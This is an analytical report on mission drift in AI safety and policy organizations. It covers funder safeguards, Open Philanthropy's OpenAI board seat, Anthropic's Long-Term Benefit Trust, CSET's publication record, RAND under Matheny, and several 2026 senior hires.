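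Concentrated funding could make drift easier to stop, because a funder who provides half of a nonprofit's budget can ask why its priorities have shifted and expect an answer, unlike someone who gives $30 a year. It also gives the funder more power to cause drift. Catherine Corrigall-Brown's 2016 review of the research, which appears in the reading list for *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course, concludes that funders can channel movements into less contentious action and more bureaucratic forms. The civil rights movement had its own direction before foundations began funding it, but an AI safety organization that began with a grant may have no independent base to support it if the funder's priorities change. Small donors are not necessarily more dependable, since contributions to SANE almost stopped after the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear testing.

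Short timelines make stability, the benefit Staggenborg found most clearly, less valuable. NARAL needed stability because the fight over *Roe* lasted 49 years, until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. An organization that expects powerful AI in three years gains little from a structure that could last for decades. The leaders of the 1930s peace campaign put speed ahead of permanence. The campaign employed 200 people at its peak and spent almost $2 million a year in 1984 dollars, but all its local chapters closed when the national office did. Founders with short timelines might accept that outcome, but they would also have less time to correct a bad appointment. If they expect powerful AI in three years and take eighteen months to discover a director's real priorities, they have already used half their time.

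## What safeguards have funders and founders tried?

If an organization takes eighteen months to discover a director's real priorities, it needs a better way to choose directors or a faster way to learn what their priorities are. Funders and founders have tried safeguards at five points, from the choice of a leader to the wording of the charter.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | Power it gives | How it can fail |
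|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the leader | Stated priorities and past conduct | Turning a candidate down | The leader changes, or faces choices nobody asked about |
| Restricting the grant | Spending outside the agreed purpose | Withholding or reclaiming money | The organization moves its other money instead |
| Holding a board seat | Plans that are not yet final | Inside information and one vote | Other directors outvote the member, or the member leaves |
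| Reviewing before renewal | Results over several years | Ending support | The review comes late, or the organization has found other money |
| Charter or trustees | Major decisions that conflict with the purpose | Replacing directors | The purpose is vague, or trustees depend on the people they oversee |

### Choosing the leader and restricting the grant

A board can avoid later problems by turning down the wrong candidate, but it has to judge from interviews and past conduct, which may not show how someone will act in a new situation. The handover at Humans in Control depended on such a judgment. A funder can keep some power after the appointment by stating that its support depends on a named leader staying, which is called a key-person condition. Open Philanthropy set one when it funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The condition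 protects the funder if the leader leaves, but it doesn't apply if the leader stays and changes priorities.

Funders can also tie money to one person's work within a larger institution. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to Yale in 2017 and Oxford in 2018, both for the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It also lists two grants to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary who wrote "Technology Roulette". The Danzig grants supported a senior national security professional whose concern about losing control of technology is public.

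The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on a stated purpose, and an auditor can check that. But the auditor may miss that the recipient has moved its other money away from that purpose. Suppose a nonprofit spends $1 million of its general funds on loss of control. A funder gives another $1 million restricted to the same work, and the director moves the original $1 million to chip controls. The nonprofit has kept its promise, but its spending on loss of control hasn't risen. The funder could instead require total spending on loss of control to reach $2 million, but it would then have to agree with the director on what counts. They might disagree, for example, about whether to include a paper on AI agents that hack into companies.

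### Paying for useful work whatever the motive

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy described a policy of asking grantees to agree with it on outputs, not beliefs. It wanted to improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would fund work with a decent chance of improving that outcome, even if the grantee had no interest in transformative AI. Few people in AI governance shared its focus, so requiring shared beliefs would have left it with few people to fund. Open Philanthropy found their lack of interest understandable, since the issues were speculative and lay beyond most planning horizons.

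One funder helped pay for a 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, and co-authors. The funder wanted more work on how to be highly confident that advanced AI systems will behave as intended, and wider awareness of how difficult that is. Flournoy did not need to want this for the same reasons.

The policy resembles an older case in which foundations got what they wanted from security professionals by paying for a specific piece of work. Open Philanthropy used the case to show how much technology governance can achieve. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a study by Ash Carter and others on nuclear weapons in the disintegrating Soviet Union. Carter presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose legislation created a program that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

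A funder that ignores motives still has to consider harm. Open Philanthropy worried about "sign uncertainty", which arises when a funder cannot tell whether reaching a goal would make things better or worse. Tighter AI rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might favor development in countries with lower safety standards. To show why this matters, the funder compared two grants of $1 million. A grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of

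0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units.

Now suppose that a third of those failures would do 100 units of harm instead of nothing. The expected value falls to

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

This riskier grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each expected unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. A funder that makes grants that are unlikely to succeed can therefore tolerate many more failures that do nothing than failures that do damage.

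The same arithmetic gives the value of a safeguard. If a restriction or a board seat cut the chance of harm from 20% to 10%, with the chance of success unchanged and no effect in the remaining cases, the grant's expected value would rise by half, from 20 to 30 units.

Agreeing on outputs works well for a report on testing methods, because the funder can describe what it wants in advance, but nobody can list the bills and emergencies a policy director will face over the next three years. Open Philanthropy did not have a concrete list of the intermediate goals it favored, because its expectations about their effects kept changing. A funder that can't specify outputs in advance has to trust the grantee's judgment in new situations, so the grantee's priorities still matter.

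### The OpenAI board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. The grant was for general support, so the funder was relying on its board seat rather than on restrictions on how the money was spent.

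The case tests that safeguard. OpenAI's own founders were among the leaders who later changed its course, so the case does not show that senior recruits cause drift.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to push for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and for close analysis of future policy problems. Weekly visits can help a director notice a change of plan much sooner than a funder who relies on an annual report.

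The funder also judged OpenAI's leadership "highly value-aligned", citing their concern about the risks of advanced AI. The two organizations had disagreed in 2015 over OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, but OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private when there were safety concerns. The funder no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though agreement is easy when nobody has to give anything up for it. It said that new disagreements would not surprise it.

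Personal ties gave Open Philanthropy better information than most grantmakers have, but made it harder to judge impartially. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

The funder planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one before any renewal. Reviewers would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and how far the funder and OpenAI's leaders agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed a significant force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether the funder's involvement was helping it become one. Both criteria are sensible, but the funder set no threshold for either. A reviewer could conclude that OpenAI was making the danger worse and still recommend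 renewal because Karnofsky was improving the organization.

The threat of ending support also lost its force. Open Philanthropy had been comfortable with the size of the grant partly because OpenAI had other money. It generally avoided providing too much of any organization's budget, because a dependent grantee answers mainly to its funder. The funder must then either give guidance that nobody else balances or leave the grantee with almost no accountability. But a grantee with other money can ignore a funder that threatens to leave. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, a hundred times the grant's annual payment. Open Philanthropy's list of governance-related grants from late 2020 includes renewals for several organizations but none for OpenAI. The list doesn't show whether the funder was dissatisfied or OpenAI no longer needed the money.

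Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Their relationship had been disclosed in 2017, but that did not prevent it from ending his board service.

Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy who had since moved to CSET, joined the board the same year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but she did not represent Open Philanthropy, whose description of the grant includes no right to name a successor. Its three years of payments had also ended, so any influence it still had depended on Toner's own convictions.

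On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the four directors kept a seat. The board had the formal authority to remove him, but Altman and his supporters could have taken the staff elsewhere. The crisis was not a straightforward fight over the mission, since the directors cited a lack of candor, but a board that dismissed a popular leader for abandoning the mission could face the same threat.

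People still disagree about what the seat achieved. One defender of the grant, who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, argued that a board member's influence is generally hard to establish because nobody knows what the other directors would have done without that member. The defender also said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. That may be true, but outsiders can hardly check it, and legal limits may prevent the people involved from disclosing more.

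The defender also denied that the grant had helped bring a dangerous company into existence, arguing that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and become partly for-profit earlier, or its other backers would have given more. A critic replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, and compared it to paying $1 million for each draw from an urn with perhaps a 1% chance of a winning ball. On those figures, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one win (1 − 0.99³⁰). The critic accepted that the effect is small for a well-funded lab. A lab that already had $300 million would have a 95% chance, and another $30 million would add little more than one percentage point. The defender thought the comparison was misleading because investors also back labs that show smaller advances and tell a good story.

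Another commenter thought the grant was a reasonable bet and the mistake was losing the seat, because people concerned about safety had given up one of their most valuable positions without a visible fight. Open Philanthropy might have easily obtained a right to name Karnofsky's successor in 2017, when OpenAI wanted the partnership. But that right would not have solved the problem in November 2023, when Toner was on the winning side of the vote and still lost her seat.

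### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, created a trust as a safeguard that does not depend on a single director. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors could use that purpose to defend almost any strategy, including a pause in training or a race to the frontier. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. The founders intended the trust to fill that gap.

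Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who hold no shares in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust would fill one seat on a five-member board, then two, and eventually three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board now has seven seats and the trust fills four. This is far more power than Open Philanthropy had with one seat on OpenAI's board.

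Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy. A defender of the trust adds that they receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company releases it. Trustees cannot block the release themselves, but must act through the directors they elect.

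That power weakens when the trust leaves a seat empty. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. This left the trust's choices with three of the six filled seats, which is no longer a majority. Under the rules then in force, a tie could normally be broken by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trustees might one day need to overrule.

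Only one of the trust's five original trustees remains, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, who had by then founded an alignment research center when he became a trustee, left in April 2024 for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Both departures are described in a company statement quoted in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

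The trust appointed Richard Fontaine in 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that received the grants for Danzig's work, and has served at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on Capitol Hill. Anthropic linked his appointment to the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. His background resembles that of the former defense official whom founders worry about hiring, but he is one of several trustees and does not direct the company's work.

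It would be unfair to infer Fontaine's priorities from his résumé, but outsiders have little else to go on. The trust does not have to make public filings, so they cannot see how he votes or what he advises. His seat on Anthropic's advisory council on national security and the public sector raises a more concrete question about his independence, because he advises the company while helping to choose the directors who oversee it.

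Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) emphasized his understanding of economic disruption. The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was still empty in late October. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the founders listed it among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

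This change in who the trustees are does not establish what they would do in a crisis. Someone who led a central bank through 2008 may take unlikely disasters very seriously. But trustees without a background in AI safety may struggle to judge a company's reassurances about loss of control, and so may defer to the people they are supposed to check.

How trustees join and leave the trust adds to this concern. Existing trustees choose new ones, in Anthropic's words, "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company a say in who oversees it. Trustees serve one-year terms and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to antagonize management, though nobody has shown that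 this affected Cuéllar's conduct. Banning trustees from joining the company for several years after they leave the trust would remove that reason, but it might also deter some good candidates.

### The trust after the public offering

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Under the terms in its preliminary October filing, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust keeps the right to elect a majority of the board's authorized seats. A single new share, held by a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Later amendments may have changed details, but under these terms ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders.

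The offering therefore changes the old argument about who could override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's own account describes "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. A defender of the trust replied that nobody could take away its right to appoint directors without its approval, and loops found support for this in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's consent before anyone converts its special stock into ordinary shares. Both sides may be right, because the failsafe could be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops examined the question in October.

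After the offering, the founders are the most important stockholders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing them to overrule the trust if the employees support them. If he is right, the trust would protect Anthropic's mission well against impatient investors but poorly against founders who changed their minds. The founders would not see a change they chose as mission drift, though the public might lose just as much from it.

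According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' special share expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. Five founders would have to leave first. If powerful AI is three years away, the founders will probably still be in charge when the hardest decisions are made, and the trust will be most independent only afterward.

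## Did CSET and RAND keep catastrophic risk on their agendas?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the longest available test of what happens when a funder worried about AI catastrophe backs people from intelligence and defense. The funder wrote down at the start what it feared and whom it trusted, and CSET has since published for seven years. Accidents and extreme risks have remained a small part of its work. CSET focused mostly on China, chips and talent from the beginning, under the director the funder trusted most, so the evidence that it drifted later is weak. Critics of RAND, a much older think tank, complained instead that a new leader's allies and funders were adding catastrophic risk to its agenda.

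### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET. It explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. If AI kept advancing quickly, governments would face more demands to act, and the effects of their actions would depend on details nobody could foresee. Good advice to officials therefore seemed one of the best ways to reduce the risks.

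The funder wanted to advise officials in national security and foreign policy, but it already agreed with Richard Danzig that people in those fields often care too much about technological superiority. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig accepted that the American military has strong reasons to seek superiority, but argued that superiority does not guarantee security. He warned that complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any single part. His example was the First World War. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* quotes him comparing the arms race to loading more and more bullets into revolvers held to humanity's head, one of which may go off even if nobody wants it to.

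Danzig's subtitle uses "loss of control" to mean more than AI systems acting against human intentions. A war that started because two militaries' systems reacted to each other would count, even if every system worked as designed. Open Philanthropy had similar dangers in mind, such as arms races and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

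Open Philanthropy then paid for a team drawn partly from the profession it was criticizing. Besides the director, it described seven founding staff and fellows, four of whom had held posts in intelligence, homeland security, defense or the military courts. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source office, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon. Another of the seven, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy and later served on OpenAI's board.

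Open Philanthropy's reservations about the grant included that useful advice on such a speculative subject might not yet be possible, and that attention to AI and security might lead to premature, harmful regulation. It did not list the risk that CSET's own staff would put superiority first. It seems to have seen that priority as a fault in CSET's audience that CSET would help correct.

Much of Open Philanthropy's confidence in CSET rested on Jason Matheny, who had proposed the center and became its first director. He led IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, from 2015 to 2018, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). Before that he had worked for years in global health and helped found New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on meat grown without animals. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation with people in defense, intelligence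 and policymaking. It also believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

Matheny was thus a former official who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns, so it did not have to make the usual choice between experience and agreement. It thought he combined the two "to a unique degree". If he did, CSET's record under him is weak evidence of how a recruit with equal standing in government but different priorities would affect an organization's agenda.

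### The departure and the next grant

The key-person condition was mild. Open Philanthropy wrote that if Matheny left, it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET and its alignment with the center's plans. It did not commit to ending its funding or name an acceptable successor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy recommends $55 million over five years |
| January 2021 | It recommends another $8 million |
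| March 2021 | CSET announces Matheny's move to the White House; Dewey Murdick becomes interim director |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy recommends $38.92 million over three years |
| July 2022 | Matheny becomes chief executive of RAND |
| September 2025 | Toner succeeds Murdick |

The January 2021 grant is not evidence about the condition, because it came before CSET changed leaders. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* still described CSET as led by Matheny. CSET announced on 8 March that he was leaving, and FedScoop reported that Murdick, CSET's director of data science, had taken over. The larger grant came five months after the announcement.

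Open Philanthropy described that grant in one short paragraph that does not mention the change of director, though it may have reconsidered carefully in private. Murdick was already a familiar figure, since he had been a program manager and office co-director at IARPA and had belonged to CSET's founding team. Toner, the funder's former analyst, was still in charge of strategy. Open Philanthropy could also have waited, because the original grant was due to run until about the beginning of 2024. Its decision to add money so early suggests it liked what it had seen.

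A less flattering explanation is that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to enforce the condition. By March 2021 it had committed $63 million to CSET, and few funders want to abandon an institution they have just built. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart, because Open Philanthropy never said what would have made it withdraw. The new money was also for general support, though intended particularly for work on security and AI, so it gave Murdick more freedom than a grant restricted to research on accidents would have.

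Murdick called the first grant a risk and the new one a "validation", according to *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, a student newspaper whose figure is slightly higher than the funder's. He said CSET now had more freedom to find the problems "most relevant to people in Washington". This is a sensible aim for a think tank, but it could also lead an organization to drift. If people in Washington prize superiority too much, the problems they find most relevant will not always be the ones Danzig wanted them to consider.

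Murdick led CSET until Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025. CSET credited Toner with shaping its strategy and research agenda since its founding. She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but CSET now lists her as executive director.

Her appointment doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced recruits gradually replace people who share a funder's concerns. CSET's top post went from a former intelligence official to another former official, and then to someone from the funder. CSET still recruits from defense for the tier below. According to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*, LaPointe, who joined in the fall of 2025, had been director of strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy and had earlier helped found a Johns Hopkins institute on making autonomous systems trustworthy.

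### What CSET published

The table below counts publications by subject on five pages of CSET's online list, *Reports*, with ten entries per page. Two pages are from 2020 (April to May, and July). The other three are from February to March 2025, mid-2026 and September 2026. Each original publication counts once, under the main subject of its title and summary, so a paper on keeping China dependent on foreign chips counts under chips. The table leaves out 21 translations of Chinese documents.

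| Main subject | 2020 (12 publications) | 2025–2026 (17 publications) |
|---|---|---|
| China and competition | 5 | 1 |
| Chips | 1 | 2 |
| Talent and industry | 5 | 3 |
| Government and military use of AI | 0 | 7 |
| Misuse and cybersecurity | 1 | 1 |
| Accidents and extreme risks | 0 | 1 |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |

On these figures, work on China fell from 42% of the total to 6%. But the translations are also China work, and with them included the share fell from 65% to 47%. A critic or a defender of CSET could honestly cite whichever count supported their view.

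The samples are also too small to show much about rare subjects. If 10% of CSET's publications in 2020 had been about accidents, a random sample of 12 would have had a 28% chance of including none of them (0.9¹²). These samples are not random either, since CSET tends to publish related papers together. Four of the seven entries on government and military use come from one series of roundtables on how the government uses AI, buys it and hires for it.

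Other evidence shows that the zeros in the table are misleading. By October 2021 CSET had published three introductory papers on AI safety, which covered the causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems. It had also warned in a policy brief that malfunctions would do more damage as these systems spread. A fourth introductory paper followed within a few months and a fifth in June 2024. In early 2022 CSET used its database of scientific papers to study how research on AI safety was developing. Toner's staff page lists all of these publications, and other staff may have written more.

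CSET took up accidents early and kept returning to them, but safety papers were a small share of its output. The Hoya counted more than 120 CSET reports after the August 2021 grant, and the four safety papers published by October would be about 3% of that number.

CSET's publications in its first two years were often about competition. One policy brief compared the AI strengths of the United States and China and recommended ways to keep the United States ahead. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) examined who was leading and which advantages mattered most. Even a paper on visas, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019), dealt with AI talent, a resource that countries compete for. CSET published all three under Matheny, within about two years of "Technology Roulette".

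The table skips 2022 to 2024, but examples from those years show a similar mixture. In May 2022 CSET published a paper on keeping chipmaking equipment production from moving abroad, partly to preserve US leverage over China. That August it mapped high-security biology laboratories. In August 2023 it examined AI on drones, satellites and ground vehicles, whose limited computing power may require additional safeguards. Three months later it published one paper on the difficulty of writing AI standards and another on China's AI workforce.

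CSET added automated AI research to its agenda in 2025. This is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which could speed up progress until people can no longer supervise it properly. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a closed workshop that summer where experts who strongly disagreed found some unexpected points of consensus and listed data that might resolve their remaining disagreements. CSET published the results in January 2026, outside the months in the table. Toner's promotion probably does not explain the workshop, which took place around the time of the change in leadership, but her earlier job in strategy might.

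CSET also addressed extreme risk in general. A mid-2026 CSET paper discusses the difficulty of estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. It proposes that policymakers use two measures, belief and plausibility, instead of the single probability they usually ask experts for. In the standard mathematics, belief is the weight of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it. If 10% of the evidence pointed to a catastrophe, 60% pointed away from one and the rest pointed neither way, belief would be 0.1 and plausibility 0.4. The gap between them would show officials how much is unknown, which a single estimate of 20% would hide.

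### Drift, or the original plan?

People who worry about senior recruits could argue that CSET drifted, although nobody appears to have published a sustained argument that it did. Open Philanthropy founded the center partly to counter an obsession with superiority. In April 2025 CSET called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". That October it held a conference on China's military use of AI, with the chairman of the House committee on China as keynote speaker. Its governance team testified to Congress on protecting American advantages over China in the most advanced AI. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, which summarized CSET's agenda for a small grant in 2024, listed work, military applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology and geopolitics, but not accidents.

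The growth of work on military adoption would probably trouble the founders of a safety nonprofit most. It was the main subject of none of the 12 publications from 2020 in the table, but of three of the ten from 2026. One of the three recommends reforming the process that approves government computer systems, to get American technology to soldiers "faster and securely". Another examines what stops the American military and its allies from using AI together for planning and decisions. Neither aim conflicts with safety in principle, and an approval process can be slow without being careful. But someone who had read only Danzig's report would not have predicted that CSET would do this work.

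People who think CSET carried out its original plan have a simpler case. The 2019 grant's first goal was to assess technology around the world, especially in countries that interest American policymakers. In 2019 that mainly meant China, and Open Philanthropy knew it was hiring a CIA analyst of Chinese technology for this work. The third goal was to prepare people for important policy jobs. Matheny's move to the White House served that goal, though it may also have tested the key-person condition.

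The funder's behavior supports this reading, at least until 2021. After CSET had spent two and a half years publishing mostly on competition and talent, Open Philanthropy granted it $38.92 million. It is hard to argue that CSET had by then abandoned a mission that its main funder was still paying for. Open Philanthropy's policy of asking grantees for useful work whatever their motives may have made it more tolerant, but a funder that agrees in advance to tolerate such work has still consented to it.

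The case is less certain after 2021, because the work on military adoption grew later. CSET made at least one of its later choices deliberately. According to its 2025 annual report, its new leaders held a strategic review and chose four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, responsible use of AI in national security, a tool for analyzing scientific research, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. CSET promised to expand the last and "double down" on the first. A published review is closer to a change of strategy than to drift, even if an outsider disagrees with the order of the priorities.

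Toner's career also complicates any contrast between insiders and recruits. She had studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing before she joined CSET, and in June 2019 she testified to a congressional commission on competition with China. She has also spoken publicly about AI systems that resist control, and after the break-in at Hugging Face she wrote in *Fortune* that it had exposed a major blind spot in AI policy. The topics that CSET staff worked on are often a poor guide to which of them came from the funder and which from the CIA.

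The table counts only one publication from 2025 and 2026 under competition, Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*. But Lohn argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless the winner knows how to turn a lead into something worth having. This is close to Danzig's point that superiority is not security, though Danzig was more concerned that the race itself would cause a disaster.

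Elsewhere CSET's staff have defended regulation as good for American competitiveness. In 2025 three of them opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and even endanger national security. A founder worried about loss of control might welcome their conclusion but dislike their reasons. Because they deny that safety and competitiveness conflict, their argument doesn't show what they would advise about a rule that made AI safer but reduced the United States' lead.

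Even Danzig's emphasis has changed. ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* presents his later paper, subtitled "The Fierce Urgency of Now", and quotes his remark that the Defense Department doesn't need a wake-up call about AI but does need "to get out of bed". Urging the Pentagon to act on AI and cybersecurity does not contradict his earlier warning about accidents. But if a think tank had made the same shift after hiring a former secretary of the navy, someone would probably have blamed the hire.

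### RAND and the opposite complaint

RAND began after the Second World War as a research project for the American air forces and became famous for its studies of nuclear strategy. It now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much of it from government clients, on subjects including defense, health and education. GovConWire's *Jason Matheny to Become RAND Corp President CEO* (2022) reported that Matheny would take over on 5 July 2022 from Michael Rich, who had led RAND since 2011. RAND's board chair praised Matheny's belief that RAND could help solve the world's most important policy problems.

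Here, a newcomer who had long worried about catastrophe joined an established institution. The complaint reached a wide audience at the end of 2023 through a Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, about effective altruism in Washington. It reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and had then played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October executive order on AI. The article treated this as a victory for the movement. It also said that some people in Congress were concerned about RAND's ties, although RAND was still being considered for a federal grant for AI safety research.

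The critics whom Politico interviewed feared a shift in priorities, as the founders of safety nonprofits did, but in the opposite direction. They thought that money and well-placed staff were pulling Washington's attention from present harms, such as racial bias and lost privacy, toward dangers with little evidence behind them. One researcher called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Another, who asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding, said that policymakers were coming to believe in existential risk because they kept hearing about it.

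Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that paying attention to catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research. He said critics had once called the funder's pandemic work speculative too, and that after COVID-19 the funder wished it had done more sooner. Samuel Hammond, an economist at another think tank and an ally of the movement, said its members had simply noticed AI's importance years before the rest of Washington.

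RAND received the grants before the executive order, but that sequence does not establish that the money bought the influence. Matheny had worked on technology and security in the same White House until 2022, and the administration might have asked for his help without any grant. The sequence also does not establish that RAND's mission had changed. RAND exists to inform policy on almost any subject, and it made its name by studying nuclear war, so catastrophe is hardly a new topic for it. Its trustees also chose Matheny after he had spent years working publicly on the risks of new technologies.

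Critics had a stronger point about independence. When Biden signed the order, which RAND had helped draft, Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust that December. Few companies had more at stake in federal AI policy than Anthropic.

Politico's clearest account of pressure on researchers concerned the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, not CSET or RAND. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors there had repeatedly pushed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center answered that its work on large biological threats had begun long before the funder's first grant in 2016, and that it did not direct its work toward existential threats. The disagreement is unresolved, but similar testimony would help in assessing RAND if it came from someone with direct knowledge who could name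 what the researchers would otherwise have studied.

Money can also change an institution's agenda without any such pressure. In 2025 RAND received a gift of $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. The gift is tiny relative to RAND's budget, but most of a think tank's money is for research that clients have requested, and even a small discretionary fund lets a chief executive start work that no client has requested. A donor who gives on these terms relies more heavily on one person's judgment than Open Philanthropy did with its key-person condition at CSET.

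If the new work is in addition to RAND's existing research, its other clients lose nothing, and the complaint is mainly about influence in Washington. If it takes researchers away from other subjects, those clients also have reason to complain. Comparing the number of RAND's publications before and after Matheny took over in July 2022 could help show which is happening, if the count separated work for government clients from work paid for by Open Philanthropy and similar donors. The comparison would also have to allow for the release of ChatGPT four months later, which led nearly every think tank in Washington to write more about AI.

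## What have safety nonprofits' senior hires of 2026 done so far?

Critics and defenders of CSET have seven years of publications to draw on. For three hires made more recently, there are only months of evidence, which cannot establish drift because drift is a lasting change. Much of that evidence comes from announcements, which organizations write to reassure donors, staff and allies. A group would probably claim that its mission was unchanged whether or not this was true. The early record is still useful because anyone who looks for drift in 2028 will need to know what these organizations were doing in 2026.

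The three hires are a navy veteran who runs a new institute for the Center for AI Safety, a climate organizer who took over Humans in Control, and a former defense official who joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The table applies the four signs of drift to them. None is known to have faced the fourth, a conflict between priorities, so the last row describes a choice that would test each of them.

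| Sign of drift | Isaac Harris, Frontier Security Institute | Jon Warnow, Humans in Control | Rebecca Hersman, GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Help national security bodies acquire, govern and use AI | Win an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | No authority to change GovAI's mission |
| Staff and money | 14 fellows from defense, intelligence and technology | Paid organizers who train volunteers | One post among at least 20 |
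| Output | Announcements and an interview | Volunteer teams and public presentations | A proposal about misuse |
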